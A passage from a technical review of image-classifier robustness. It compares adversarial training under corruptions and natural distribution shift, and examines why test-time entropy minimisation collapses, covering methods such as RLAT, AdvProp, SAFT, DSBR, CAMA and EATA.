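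Across 15 datasets, the new method averaged 33.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, compared with 31.6% for the best earlier method, and it was ahead on ten of the datasets. Most of that lead may not hold for larger perturbations. Averaged over PGD attacks at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, the new method scored 19.5% and PMG-AFT, one of the earlier methods, scored 19.3%. The new method led by 1.7 points at 1/255, so it must have been slightly behind PMG-AFT on average at the two larger bounds.

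Adding the weighted term to plain adversarial fine-tuning raised robust accuracy under PGD from 30.4% to 33.6% and clean accuracy from 45.6% to 51.5%. But the term includes both a comparison with the original CLIP and a confidence weight. Naghavian and Tavassolipour don't report a run with the comparison alone, so the weight may contribute little to these gains.

### Overconfident teachers

Lee and Chung study adversarial distillation, in which a small network, the student, learns to match a large robust network, the teacher, on adversarial images. One would expect a more robust teacher to produce a more robust student. With a standard distillation method and a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, they found otherwise:

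| Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's AutoAttack accuracy | Transferable examples |
|---|---|---|
| 56.9% | 52.2% | 98% |
| 64.2% | 50.9% | 68% |
| 63.4% | 41.1% | 15% |
| 73.7% | 44.1% | 20% |

An adversarial example made against the student is transferable if the teacher's prediction on it is closer to the teacher's prediction under its own worst perturbation than to its prediction on the original image. The teachers in the last two rows were mostly unaffected by the student's perturbations and predicted the true class with very high confidence. Their outputs therefore contained almost no information beyond the label, such as which other classes the image resembles, and the students overfitted. When Lee and Chung made a good teacher's outputs more confident by mixing in the true labels, the student became less stable.

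Their method multiplies each image's distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's adversarial example. An output of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gets a weight of 0.80, and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) gets 0.11. With the 73.7% teacher, the student reached 50.3% robust accuracy, compared with 44.9% for the best earlier distillation method and 46.5% for TRADES without a teacher. Clean accuracy was about the same as with the earlier method.

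The weighting limits the damage from an overconfident teacher but doesn't let the student benefit from that teacher's extra robustness. The same student reached 52.7% with a weaker, less confident teacher, and the best earlier method reached 52.6%.

### Why the directions differ

| Method | Confidence measured on | Images that count more |
|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training | Unlabelled images, when choosing them | Confident |
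| Denoised fine-tuning | Denoised copies | Confident |
| CLIP weighting | Adversarial images with true labels | Uncertain |
| Adversarial distillation | Adversarial images, by the teacher | Uncertain |

Whether to favor high-confidence or low-confidence training examples depends on what could be wrong with them. A web picture may show none of the classes, and a denoised copy may show a different object from the original. In these cases, low confidence suggests that the image and its label don't match, and training on a mismatched pair would teach the network a mistake.

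In the CLIP experiments, a perturbation of 1/255 is too small to change what an image shows, so the label is almost certainly right, and low confidence means the network hasn't yet learned to resist the attack on that image. In distillation, by contrast, the student needs information beyond the label, and a teacher's uncertain output contains more of it than a confident one.

Moving a weighting rule from one setting to another could therefore do harm. Suppose robust self-training used the CLIP weighting in its third step, with pseudo-labels in place of true ones. If the network gave a wrongly labelled image a probability of 0.1 for its pseudo-label, that image would get a weight of 0.9, while a correctly labelled one at 0.8 would get 0.2, so training would concentrate on the labelling mistakes.

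## Whether adversarial training helps under distribution shift

Adversarial training limits a classifier's loss inside a small ball around each training image. In 2019, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues made the broader claim that improving robustness to attacks should also improve robustness to corruptions, though their results were mixed.

The case for adversarial training under distribution shift is strongest for random noise. If a decision boundary is flat and lies at distance D from an image, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves the image across it with probability Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, D is only 0.23, although the noise moves a CIFAR-10 image a total distance of about 5.5. Almost all of that movement is parallel to the boundary. If adversarial training increased D to 0.30, the error rate would fall to about 0.1%.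 Training against small worst-case changes can therefore help against much larger random ones.

Fog and blur are not random in this way, and most corruptions lie far outside the ball. A bound of 8/255 lets an attacker move a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.74. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, measured the ℓ2 distance for the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. At the middle severity, the average exceeds 1.74 for all but one, and for fog it is 7.2. Any benefit on those corruptions has to come from the features that adversarial training leads the network to use.

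### Standard adversarial training on ImageNet-C

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, took ImageNet networks that other groups had adversarially trained and tested them on ImageNet-C. These are some of the accuracies for a ResNet-50:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 39.2% | 29.1% |
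| Fog | 45.8% | 5.8% |
| Contrast | 39.1% | 7.8% |
| Defocus blur | 38.7% | 21.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3% | 20.5% |
| Glass blur | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| JPEG compression | 53.4% | 56.3% |
| Pixelation | 44.8% | 53.4% |

A ResNet-152 with extra denoising layers did no better. Its average accuracy fell from 45.0% to 35.0%, and its accuracy in fog fell from 49.1% to 4.6%.

Fog and contrast account for almost half of the ResNet-50's average loss. On the other 13 corruptions it lost about 6 points, while its clean accuracy fell by about 15 points, from 75.2% to 60.5%. Much of the remaining loss may therefore come from the network being a worse classifier in general. Training AlexNet against universal perturbations also reduced accuracy in fog, from 18.1% to 4.3%, although average accuracy rose slightly, from 21.1% to 22.2%.

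Rusak and colleagues had more success with a different adversary. They trained a small network to generate noise that maximizes the classifier's loss. The noise was either independent at each pixel or correlated only between close neighbours. They updated the classifier and the generator alternately and kept half of every batch clean. The noise was far larger than in an ordinary attack, moving each image by an ℓ2 distance of 70 or more, while a bound of 4/255 allows about 6 at that image size. Fine-tuning a pre-trained ResNet-50 this way raised its ImageNet-C accuracy to 50.4% and left its clean accuracy at 76.1%.

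Most of that gain doesn't require an adversary. On the corruptions other than noise, fine-tuning on plain Gaussian noise of a well-chosen strength gave 47.1%, and fine-tuning with correlated adversarial noise gave 47.0%.

### The frequency account

To explain why adversarial training helps with pixelation but greatly reduces accuracy in fog, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, examined the spatial frequencies that each corruption changes. Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves make up the smooth changes across large areas, and high-frequency waves make up fine detail. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies.

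Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so a larger share of its energy is at high frequencies than in a natural image. Blur removes high frequencies. Lowering the contrast pulls every pixel towards the average, so the change is a faint negative of the image and, like the image, is mostly low-frequency. Fog also mainly changes the low frequencies.

Ordinary networks use both low and high frequencies in an image. Yin and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet images with all but the highest frequencies removed, and these networks reached about 50% accuracy using detail that people can hardly see. An attacker can disrupt such detail with a very small perturbation, so adversarial training makes the network rely more on low frequencies. This should improve accuracy under noise and blur but reduce it in fog and at low contrast.

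They tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding one wave at a time to the test images, always with the same ℓ2 norm. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest. When random noise was confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one. Like adversarial training, filtering out high frequencies before images reached an ordinary network improved accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it in fog and at low contrast.

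At least one of the account's predictions is wrong. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Matching a corruption's frequencies in training is evidently not enough to make a network robust to it, perhaps because fog has a structure that random noise lacks.

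The ImageNet results also don't fit neatly. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 did worse than the ordinary one under Gaussian noise, and its lower clean accuracy doesn't explain this, because it also kept a smaller share of that accuracy under noise (34% versus 39%). The ResNet-152 fits better, because its accuracy under Gaussian noise barely changed (35.7% to 35.2%) while its average accuracy fell by ten points.

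### Smaller perturbations

The networks in these tests came from research on attacks, so their developers had chosen the perturbation bounds with attackers in mind. Kireev and colleagues suspected that those bounds were too large for corruptions and searched for better ones. On CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-18 averaged about 74.6% accuracy with ordinary training, 73.8% with adversarial training at the usual bound of 8/255, and 82.7% with adversarial training at 1/255.

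They repeated the search with ℓ2 bounds, where the best value was 0.1, and developed a version called RLAT that perturbs the activations of several layers as well as the pixels. They also ran everything on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of ImageNet's classes:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 47.7% |
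| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 48.4% |
| RLAT | 93.1% | 84.1% | 48.8% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 55.2% |
| AugMix with consistency term | 95.0% | 88.6% | 59.3% |
| The same plus RLAT | 94.8% | 89.6% | 61.1% |

AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of each image, and its consistency term penalises differences between the predictions on them. Training with Gaussian noise has an unfair advantage in this table because Gaussian noise is also one of the 15 test corruptions.

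Adversarial training raises average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, but not accuracy on every corruption. With the ℓ2 bound, accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 47.1% to 83.4%, and the three noise corruptions together account for about two thirds of the average improvement. Accuracy fell from 88.5% to 77.5% under fog and from 76.4% to 63.5% under contrast. Even with the bound reduced to 0.01, accuracy under contrast fell to 72.3%. The best bound also varied by corruption, at 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise.

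On ImageNet-100-C, adversarial training alone adds about one point or less. It helps more there as a supplement, since adding RLAT to AugMix gained about two points.

Kireev and colleagues picked the bounds by accuracy on the test corruptions, which could inflate the results. When they picked them again using four other corruptions, they got the same bounds in all but one case, where the test accuracy didn't change. Calibration error on CIFAR-10-C fell too, from 16.6% to 10.5% with the ℓ2 bound.

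They also explain why worst-case perturbations can be a better choice than random noise applied to every image. Gaussian noise in thousands of dimensions almost always has nearly the same length, so a network trained only on noisy images gets almost no examples closer to the originals. Its loss was lowest at about the noise level used in training and higher on cleaner images. Adversarial training also covers perturbations smaller than the maximum size. For Gaussian noise, leaving half the training images clean mostly fixes this problem.

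### AdvProp and separate normalisation

Another way to limit the damage is to keep the original images in training and stop the two kinds of image from interfering with each other. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, argue that adversarial images have different statistics inside the network, so a normalisation layer that computes one mean and one standard deviation for both gets both wrong. Their method, AdvProp, gives the network a second set of normalisation layers and shares all the other weights. Each update has four steps:

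1. Make an adversarial copy of each image in the batch, running the attack through the second set of layers.
2. Compute the loss on the original images with the main layers.
3. Compute the loss on the adversarial copies with the second set.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights.

After training, the developer discards the second set. The bounds are small, from 1 to 4 on the 0–255 scale.

Before introducing AdvProp, *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* reports an experiment that trained EfficientNets on adversarial examples for 175 epochs and then fine-tuned them on clean images, the reverse of the usual order. An EfficientNet-B3 trained only on adversarial examples had 78.2% clean accuracy, compared with 81.7% for ordinary training. Fine-tuning on clean images raised it to 81.5%. The larger B7 reached 84.8% after fine-tuning, 0.3 points better than ordinary training but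 below the 85.2% it reached with AdvProp.

The gains on shifted images, before and after AdvProp, depend on the size of the network:

| Network | ImageNet-C, mCE | ImageNet-A accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 70.7 → 66.2 | 6.7% → 7.1% | 13.1% → 14.6% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 62.9 → 57.8 | 17.9% → 18.0% | 17.8% → 21.4% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 62.3 → 56.2 | 29.4% → 34.4% | 20.8% → 24.4% |
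| EfficientNet-B7 | 59.4 → 52.9 | 37.7% → 44.7% | 21.8% → 26.6% |

Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in the style of other pictures, which destroys the texture and keeps the shapes.

Higher standard accuracy may explain most of AdvProp's seven-point gain on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues found that, for networks better than a ResNet-50, each extra point of standard accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. At that rate, AdvProp's 0.7-point gain on ImageNet would account for about 5.6 of the seven points. This estimate is rough because Taori and colleagues measured standard accuracy using only the 200 ImageNet classes that appear in ImageNet-A.

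Kireev and colleagues doubt that the second set of layers matters for corruptions. In their test on CIFAR-10-C, AdvProp averaged 82.9% and plain ℓ∞ training with a small bound averaged 82.7%, but the two differed on individual corruptions. AdvProp kept 88.2% accuracy in fog, almost the same as ordinary training, and gave up some of the improvement under noise. It also had higher clean accuracy. The test used a ResNet-18 on small images, so it is weak evidence about the large EfficientNets, where AdvProp helped most.

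*Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (2020) describes a similar method that keeps both sets of layers after training. It uses the main set for test images close to the training data, including ImageNet-C, and the second set for sketches and stylised images. It measures closeness by how much accuracy a standard network loses on the new images, so choosing between the two sets requires labels from the target domain.

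### Natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, many of them adversarially trained. Among the models that weren't trained in the standard way, effective robustness to PGD attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, a new set of ordinary photographs. For effective robustness to image corruptions, the correlation with ImageNet-V2 was 0.24. In these models, resistance to PGD attacks therefore barely predicted robustness on the new photographs.

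Small changes between video frames are a partial exception. Two of the tests take a frame from a video and score the network on the worst of the 20 or so frames around it, which look almost the same to a person. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the first test and 4.9 on the second. But these networks start from a lower accuracy. On the worst frames, they were 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 in the first test and 0.7 points less accurate in the second, so a developer would have been better off with the ordinary network.

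ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys and other renditions, is a clearer exception. One network trained with PGD and denoising layers was 5.7 points more accurate on it than its ordinary counterpart, and had the highest effective robustness of any network trained without extra data, 22.7 points. AdvProp had the highest accuracy in that group, 57.8%. A plausible reason is that adversarial training makes networks depend less on texture, which renditions change, and more on shape.

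If so, the perturbations may have to be fairly large. Kireev and colleagues tested their ImageNet-100 networks, with bounds chosen for corruptions, on the matching classes of three other test sets:

| Training | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.9% | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 5.0% | 33.2% | 18.1% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 5.5% | 33.2% | 17.7% |
| RLAT | 6.3% | 33.1% | 17.7% |

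Training with the small perturbations that work well for corruptions made no difference on renditions, and the changes on ImageNet-A were too small to mean much. Choosing a perturbation bound for one kind of shift may therefore require giving up the benefit on another.

### A theorem about misleading correlations

A shift can also change which things appear together. If most waterbirds in the training set are photographed over water, a network can learn to recognise the water, and it will then misclassify a duck standing in a field. Moayeri and colleagues (2022) concluded that adversarial training makes networks rely more on such cues. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) examine when that is true in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*.

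Their model has two classes and two features. The core feature (the bird) always agrees with the label. The spurious feature (the background) agrees with it in a fraction ζ of the training examples. Each feature follows a bell curve around its mean, and its separability measures how easily a classifier can tell its two values apart. Training first fits the best linear classifier to clean data. It then moves every training example by ε in the direction that most worsens this classifier's predictions, and fits a new classifier to the result. The test data are balanced, so the background gives no information about the label.

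In the simplest case, each feature is a single number with variance 1, and its mean is ±μ₁ for the bird and ±μ₂ for the background. The attack shifts the two features by εδ₁ and εδ₂. The theorem then gives the new classifier's weights as

w₁ = μ₁ − εδ₁ and w₂ = cμ₂ − εδ₂

where c satisfies

c = tanh( ½ log(ζ/(1−ζ)) − μ₂w₂(w₁² − εδ₂w₂) / (w₁² + w₂²) )

(The paper prints the clean classifier's value in place of c at two points. Maximising the paper's own formula for training accuracy gives the version here.)

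Solving this with ζ = 0.95 and an ℓ∞ perturbation of ε = 0.1 gives opposite results for two cases:

| Means | Background weight ÷ bird weight | Accuracy on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Bird 1, background 2 | 0.89 → 1.26 | 63.1% → 57.9% |
| Bird 2, background 1 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 96.4% → 96.5% |

An ℓ∞ attack subtracts the same amount from both features, which removes a larger share of the weaker one. The classifier then relies more on the stronger feature. If that feature is the background, training on the perturbed data hurts performance under distribution shift. A less reliable background is also a weaker signal, because its average agreement with the label is only (2ζ − 1)μ₂. An ℓ2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight, so it doesn't favor the stronger feature in the same way.

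This matches the conditions that Wang, Pan and Wang report for ε = 0.01 and means between 0.5 and 3. Both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce accuracy on balanced data when the correlation is strong and the background is easier to separate than the bird. ℓ∞ perturbations can increase accuracy when the correlation is moderate, or when it is strong but the bird is easier to separate. They found no consistent benefit from ℓ2 perturbations.

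Their experiments on artificial data agree with the theory, including runs that generated new perturbations at every training step. But all the experiments use linear classifiers with two features, and nobody has a good way to measure separability in photographs. The theorem is best taken as a reason to expect mixed results and a warning about datasets where the background is the easiest thing to learn.

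### Sparse adversarial fine-tuning

Fine-tuning all of a network's weights on adversarial examples can overwrite features that it needs under distribution shift. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) found in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* that 5% of the weights in a vision transformer received 68% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Their method, SAFT, runs one epoch of adversarial training to find these weights, then fine-tunes only them.

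On CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255, SAFT reached 82.6% clean accuracy and 41.6% under AutoAttack. Updating every weight gave 85.0% and 41.2%. LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, gave 79.5% and 38.6%.

They then tested the networks on shifted images, with the corruptions at their highest severity. CIFAR-10.1 is a re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, and the CINIC-10 images come from ImageNet but show the same ten classes. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack and under twenty-step PGD:

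| Test set | Before adversarial fine-tuning | All weights | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | – | 72.8% / 25.1% | 66.5% / 27.1% | 70.0% / 28.2% |
| CINIC-10 | – | 60.6% / 22.5% | 56.8% / 23.3% | 59.1% / 24.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 77.0% / 0.0% | 69.6% / 25.2% | 65.5% / 26.8% | 68.3% / 27.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 55.0% / 0.0% | 43.8% / 11.4% | 41.8% / 11.4% | 43.8% / 12.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 35.2% / 0.0% | 19.5% / 2.6% | 17.0% / 0.9% | 17.7% / 2.8% |

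SAFT has the best accuracy on images that are both shifted and under attack. Without an attack, every form of adversarial fine-tuning made the network worse on all three sets of corruptions. Freezing most of the weights didn't prevent this, and updating all of them worked as well or slightly better.

The fine-tuned networks lost fewer percentage points to the corruptions than the original network did, but their final accuracy was lower. On CIFAR-10, the original network fell from 96.3% on clean images to 77.0% on corrupted ones, while SAFT fell from 82.6% to 68.3%. For the two re-collected sets, the original network's figures are missing, so we cannot tell whether adversarial fine-tuning helped or did harm.

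These runs used a perturbation bound of 8/255, at which Kireev and colleagues saw no benefit on CIFAR-10-C. Running SAFT at 1/255 would show whether the choice of weights matters when the bound suits the task.

### Adversarial training and self-learning side by side

Self-learning, which adapts a network with pseudo-labels or entropy minimisation, has been tested on several of the same benchmarks. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, average accuracies from the two lines of research are:

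| Method | Accuracy | Unlabelled target images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.2% | No |
| Standard adversarial training | 29.1% | No |
| Adversarial noise training | 50.4% | No |
| New normalisation statistics | 50.1% | Yes |
| Tent (entropy minimisation) | 56.0% | Yes |

The comparison is closer on CIFAR-10-C, where both approaches started from AugMix networks with almost the same error. Adding RLAT cut the error from 11.4% to 10.4%, and entropy minimisation cut it from 11.2% to 8.5%, though on a different architecture. On ImageNet-R, robust pseudo-labelling added almost ten points to a ResNet-50's accuracy, compared with 5.7 for the best adversarially trained network in Taori and colleagues' collection.

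Self-learning is ahead in all three comparisons, but it uses information that adversarial training lacks. It adapts the network to each corruption separately, for example by using unlabeled foggy images before developers measure the network's accuracy on those same images. An adversarially trained network has to handle all 15 corruptions with one set of weights and no earlier access to the corrupted images. The first three rows of the ImageNet-C table are therefore useful for choosing a method before deployment, when the shift is unknown, and the last two for choosing one once the new images have begun to arrive.

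Seeing the target images helps a lot. Just recomputing the normalisation statistics on them accounts for 11 of the 17 points that Tent gains over ordinary training. A fair comparison of the two training signals would include this step in both methods.

Test-time adaptation might help adversarial training more than it helps most methods. Adversarial training does worst on fog and low contrast, which change the average and spread of values across a whole image, and recomputing the network's normalisation statistics corrects these quantities. Kireev and colleagues cite work by Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021) that combines adversarially trained models with test-time adaptation, which comes closest to a comparison with equal access to the test images. A full comparison would fine-tune copies of one network with and without adversarial examples, then adapt every copy to the same unlabelled images,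 both with and without entropy minimisation.

Using Noisy Student for the comparison also equalises access, because this self-trained network sees no test images in advance. In Taori and colleagues' collection, its effective robustness was 1.1 points on ImageNet-V2 and 2.4 and 7.4 points on the two video tests. The adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points on the video tests, but only by starting from much lower accuracy, while Noisy Student was among the most accurate networks overall.

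This comparison is still unequal because Noisy Student used 300 million extra images, but they may not explain all of Noisy Student's advantage. A ResNet-101 trained on the same collection without self-training had an effective robustness of −0.2 points on ImageNet-V2, although it was also a much smaller and older network.

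## When confidence is a bad guide

Self-learning did well in those comparisons partly because researchers usually adapted a fresh copy of the network to each corruption, measured its accuracy and then discarded it. A deployed classifier keeps adapting, so each update builds on the mistakes of earlier ones.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a benchmark called CCC to test this. Each run is a stream of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually gives way to another while the difficulty stays constant. At medium difficulty, an unadapted ResNet-50 was 17.3% accurate. Recomputing its normalisation statistics raised that to 27.9%, but Tent, which also minimises entropy, ended up at 1.4%. Press and colleagues call this collapse, which they define as accuracy falling below that of the unadapted network.

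### How one class takes over

Take a classifier with two equally common classes, A and B. Let z be the score for A minus the score for B, so the classifier gives A a probability of p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and predicts A whenever z is positive. On ordinary images, z is 2 for every A and −2 for every B. A distribution shift then adds the same amount to every z. Entropy minimisation can change only one weight, a correction b that the network also adds to every z.

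Lowering the entropy of the prediction for one image pushes b in proportion to z · p(1 − p). This push is zero at the decision boundary, strongest a short distance from it, and weak far away, where the prediction is already confident.

| Shift | z for A and B | Push from A | Push from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 and −1.0 | +0.14 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| 1.8 | 3.8 and −0.2 | +0.08 | −0.05 | +0.03 |

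In the first row, b falls until it cancels the shift, which is how entropy minimisation should work. In the second, the B images are too close to the boundary to push b down strongly enough, so b rises and they cross the boundary. After that, every image pushes b up. The outcome changes from recovery to collapse at a shift of just over 1.6.

The classifier in the second row falls from 100% accuracy to 50% as it adapts. Collapse also gives it a lower loss than correcting the shift would. Average entropy is 0.37 nats when the shift is fully corrected, but approaches zero when the classifier confidently labels every image A.

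### The two phases

The usual argument for entropy minimisation is that confident predictions are mostly right, so a network can learn from them. To test this, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, used Tent to adapt a network to images with moderate Gaussian noise and measured its accuracy on a held-out set. Accuracy rose by 12.4 points when they used all the images. It still rose by 10.5 points when they removed every image the network had initially classified correctly. These made up 45% of the images and had much lower entropy than average. When they removed every image whose true class was among the network's top ten guesses, accuracy rose by 7.9 points.

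Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on confident, correct examples. To find its source, the researchers tracked the network's embeddings, the internal features from which the last layer computes its scores, over up to 50,000 updates. Using 16 broad classes, they measured how tightly the embeddings clustered and how far the clusters lay from each class's average embedding on clean images.

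At first the clusters tighten and stay close to the clean averages, and accuracy rises, with a correlation of 0.70 between the change in clustering and the change in accuracy. Later the clusters drift away from the clean averages and accuracy falls, with a correlation of −0.79 between the change in distance and the change in accuracy. The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases across both phases, so tight, confident clusters cannot be used to tell when the second phase has begun. The number of updates before accuracy peaks also varies with the data, which makes it hard to choose a stopping point in advance.

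Confidence is a poor estimate of accuracy even before adaptation. Press and colleagues found that a ResNet-50's average confidence was off from its accuracy by a mean of 26 points across 23 datasets, and by 54 points on infographics. They got a better estimate by adapting the network briefly and counting how many of its predictions changed, giving more weight to changes in confident predictions. This estimate was off by 5.8 points, compared with 8.2 for the best earlier method.

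### Predictions that start out biased

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace collapse to a bias that exists before the first update. They trained a network to recognise tumours in tissue images from one hospital, then adapted it to images from others. They also adapted an ImageNet network to heavy fog. The table shows how often each network predicted one particular class:

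| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C, fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

They attribute this to distribution shift moving the features of one class towards those of another, until the two clusters partly merge on one side of the decision boundary. The boundary does not move, because these methods usually update only the normalisation layers. Similar images produce similar gradients, so entropy minimisation tightens the merged cluster as if it were a single class. More images then fall on the dominant side, and the next update starts from a larger bias.

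Their remedy, Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), gives every predicted class the same total weight in the loss:

loss = average of H(x) / (K · P(ŷ))

Here H(x) is the entropy of the prediction on image x, K is the number of classes, and P(ŷ) is the share of recent images assigned to the same class as x. At hospital 5, each image classified as normal would start with a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59, and each image classified as a tumour with a weight of 3.33. With 1,000 classes, a single batch isn't enough to estimate how common each prediction is, so DSBR keeps a running average.

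These are some of the accuracies they report, with ImageNet-C at its highest severity. ROID is an earlier method that keeps averaging the adapted weights with the original ones:

| Method | Tissue, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 87.4% | 31.4% | 39.8% |
| Tent | 87.9% | 32.2% | 51.9% |
| SAR | 87.4% | 36.7% | 54.2% |
| ROID | 94.8% | 46.8% | 64.6% |
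| DSBR | 96.5% | 49.7% | 64.9% |

On the tissue images, Tent's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, for a substantial fraction of the hospital pairs. Its average accuracy doesn't show these failures. DSBR never collapsed, and since it changes only the weight of each predicted class, this is good evidence that biased predictions cause Tent's collapse.

However, the tests suit the method because about half of the tissue images show tumours. In a screening programme, where tumours are rare, DSBR would greatly amplify the few tumour predictions, including the wrong ones. It also did less well when images of the same class arrived together. In that test, the vision transformer reached 56.2% with DSBR and 86.4% with ROID. If the network already assigns every image to one class, all the weights are equal and DSBR is equivalent to entropy minimisation.

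### Collapse in vision-language models

In *CAMA*, Kang and Guo (2026) studied CLIP and other models that match images to short texts. CLIP's image features all point in roughly the same direction, and corruption makes them more alike. On CIFAR-10 images, heavy noise raised the average cosine similarity between two images' features from 0.79 to 0.92. If the features are nearly identical, the same text will be the closest match for almost all of them.

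Kang and Guo prove that entropy minimisation worsens a classifier's bias towards one class. A prediction's entropy H is never less than −log of its top probability, so the top class has a probability of at least e⁻ᴴ. If every image in a batch has the same top class, that class's average probability is therefore at least e to the power of minus the average entropy. This minimum is about 61% when the average entropy is 0.5 nats and about 90% when it is 0.1.

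They also prove that images whose features lie close enough together must share a top class, but the condition is probably too strict for real images. The top class's score must exceed the next by more than twice the largest distance between any image's features and their common direction. At an average similarity of 0.92, a typical distance is about 0.29, so the gap would have to exceed 0.57, which is very large for texts that differ by only a word or two. The proof shows how similar features can bias predictions, but it doesn't establish that the measured compression is enough to do so.

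Their method, CAMA, adds a second term to entropy minimisation:

average of H(pᵢ) + λ · KL( p̄ ‖ π )

Here p̄ is the average prediction over the batch, and π is an estimate of how common each class is. The second term grows when the batch as a whole favours some classes more than π does. With two equally common classes and identical predictions on every image, the loss simplifies to λ log 2 + (1 − λ)H, which is lowest with all the probability on one class if λ is below 1, and at 50–50 if λ is above 1. Kang and Guo prove the general version of this result. Collapse therefore isn't the best solution in this extreme case when λ is above 1, but a classifier that answers 50–50 on every image is no more useful than a collapsed one.

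CAMA estimates π from the first few batches, before it updates any weights. It uses only the order in which the model ranks the classes for each image, because the corruption bias inflates the probabilities. On CIFAR-10-C, using the model's average probabilities as π gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for the rank-based estimate and 79.6% for the true class frequencies. But CIFAR-10's test classes are equally common, so assuming equal frequencies would have worked just as well there.

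These are average accuracies for one CLIP model at the highest severity:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 61.2% | 35.8% | 24.5% |
| Tent | 62.0% | 38.0% | 25.2% |
| SAR | 67.4% | 41.2% | 29.7% |
| Best earlier method | 73.9% | 44.5% | 32.4% |
| CAMA | 79.5% | 48.8% | 34.9% |

Tent's average again hides a collapse on the noise corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, where it cut accuracy from 44.7% to 24.0%. Kang and Guo tested seven models in all, and Tent collapsed on some CIFAR-10 corruptions in six of them, typically assigning between 61% and 96% of the images to one class. CAMA prevented all of these collapses and had the highest accuracy in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark.

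### Filters, resets and frozen teachers

Before these accounts, researchers mostly tried to stop collapse by choosing images more carefully or by keeping the weights near their original values. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) did both. Its method, EATA, skips images whose prediction entropy exceeds 40% of the maximum. With ten classes, that excludes most predictions with confidence below about 0.8. Of the rest, EATA skips any whose prediction resembles the running average and counts the more confident ones more heavily. A penalty discourages changes to the weights that matter most on ordinary images.

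The filters helped in short tests. On ImageNet-C images with heavy Gaussian noise, Tent had an error of 71.6%. Filtering by entropy cut this to 65.7%, and skipping similar images cut it to 65.0% while training on fewer than half as many images.

CCC gives a less favourable picture of confident images. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on a shorter stream, which joins the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions end to end, and on CCC at medium difficulty:

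| Method | Shorter stream | CCC, medium |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| EATA's filters only | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

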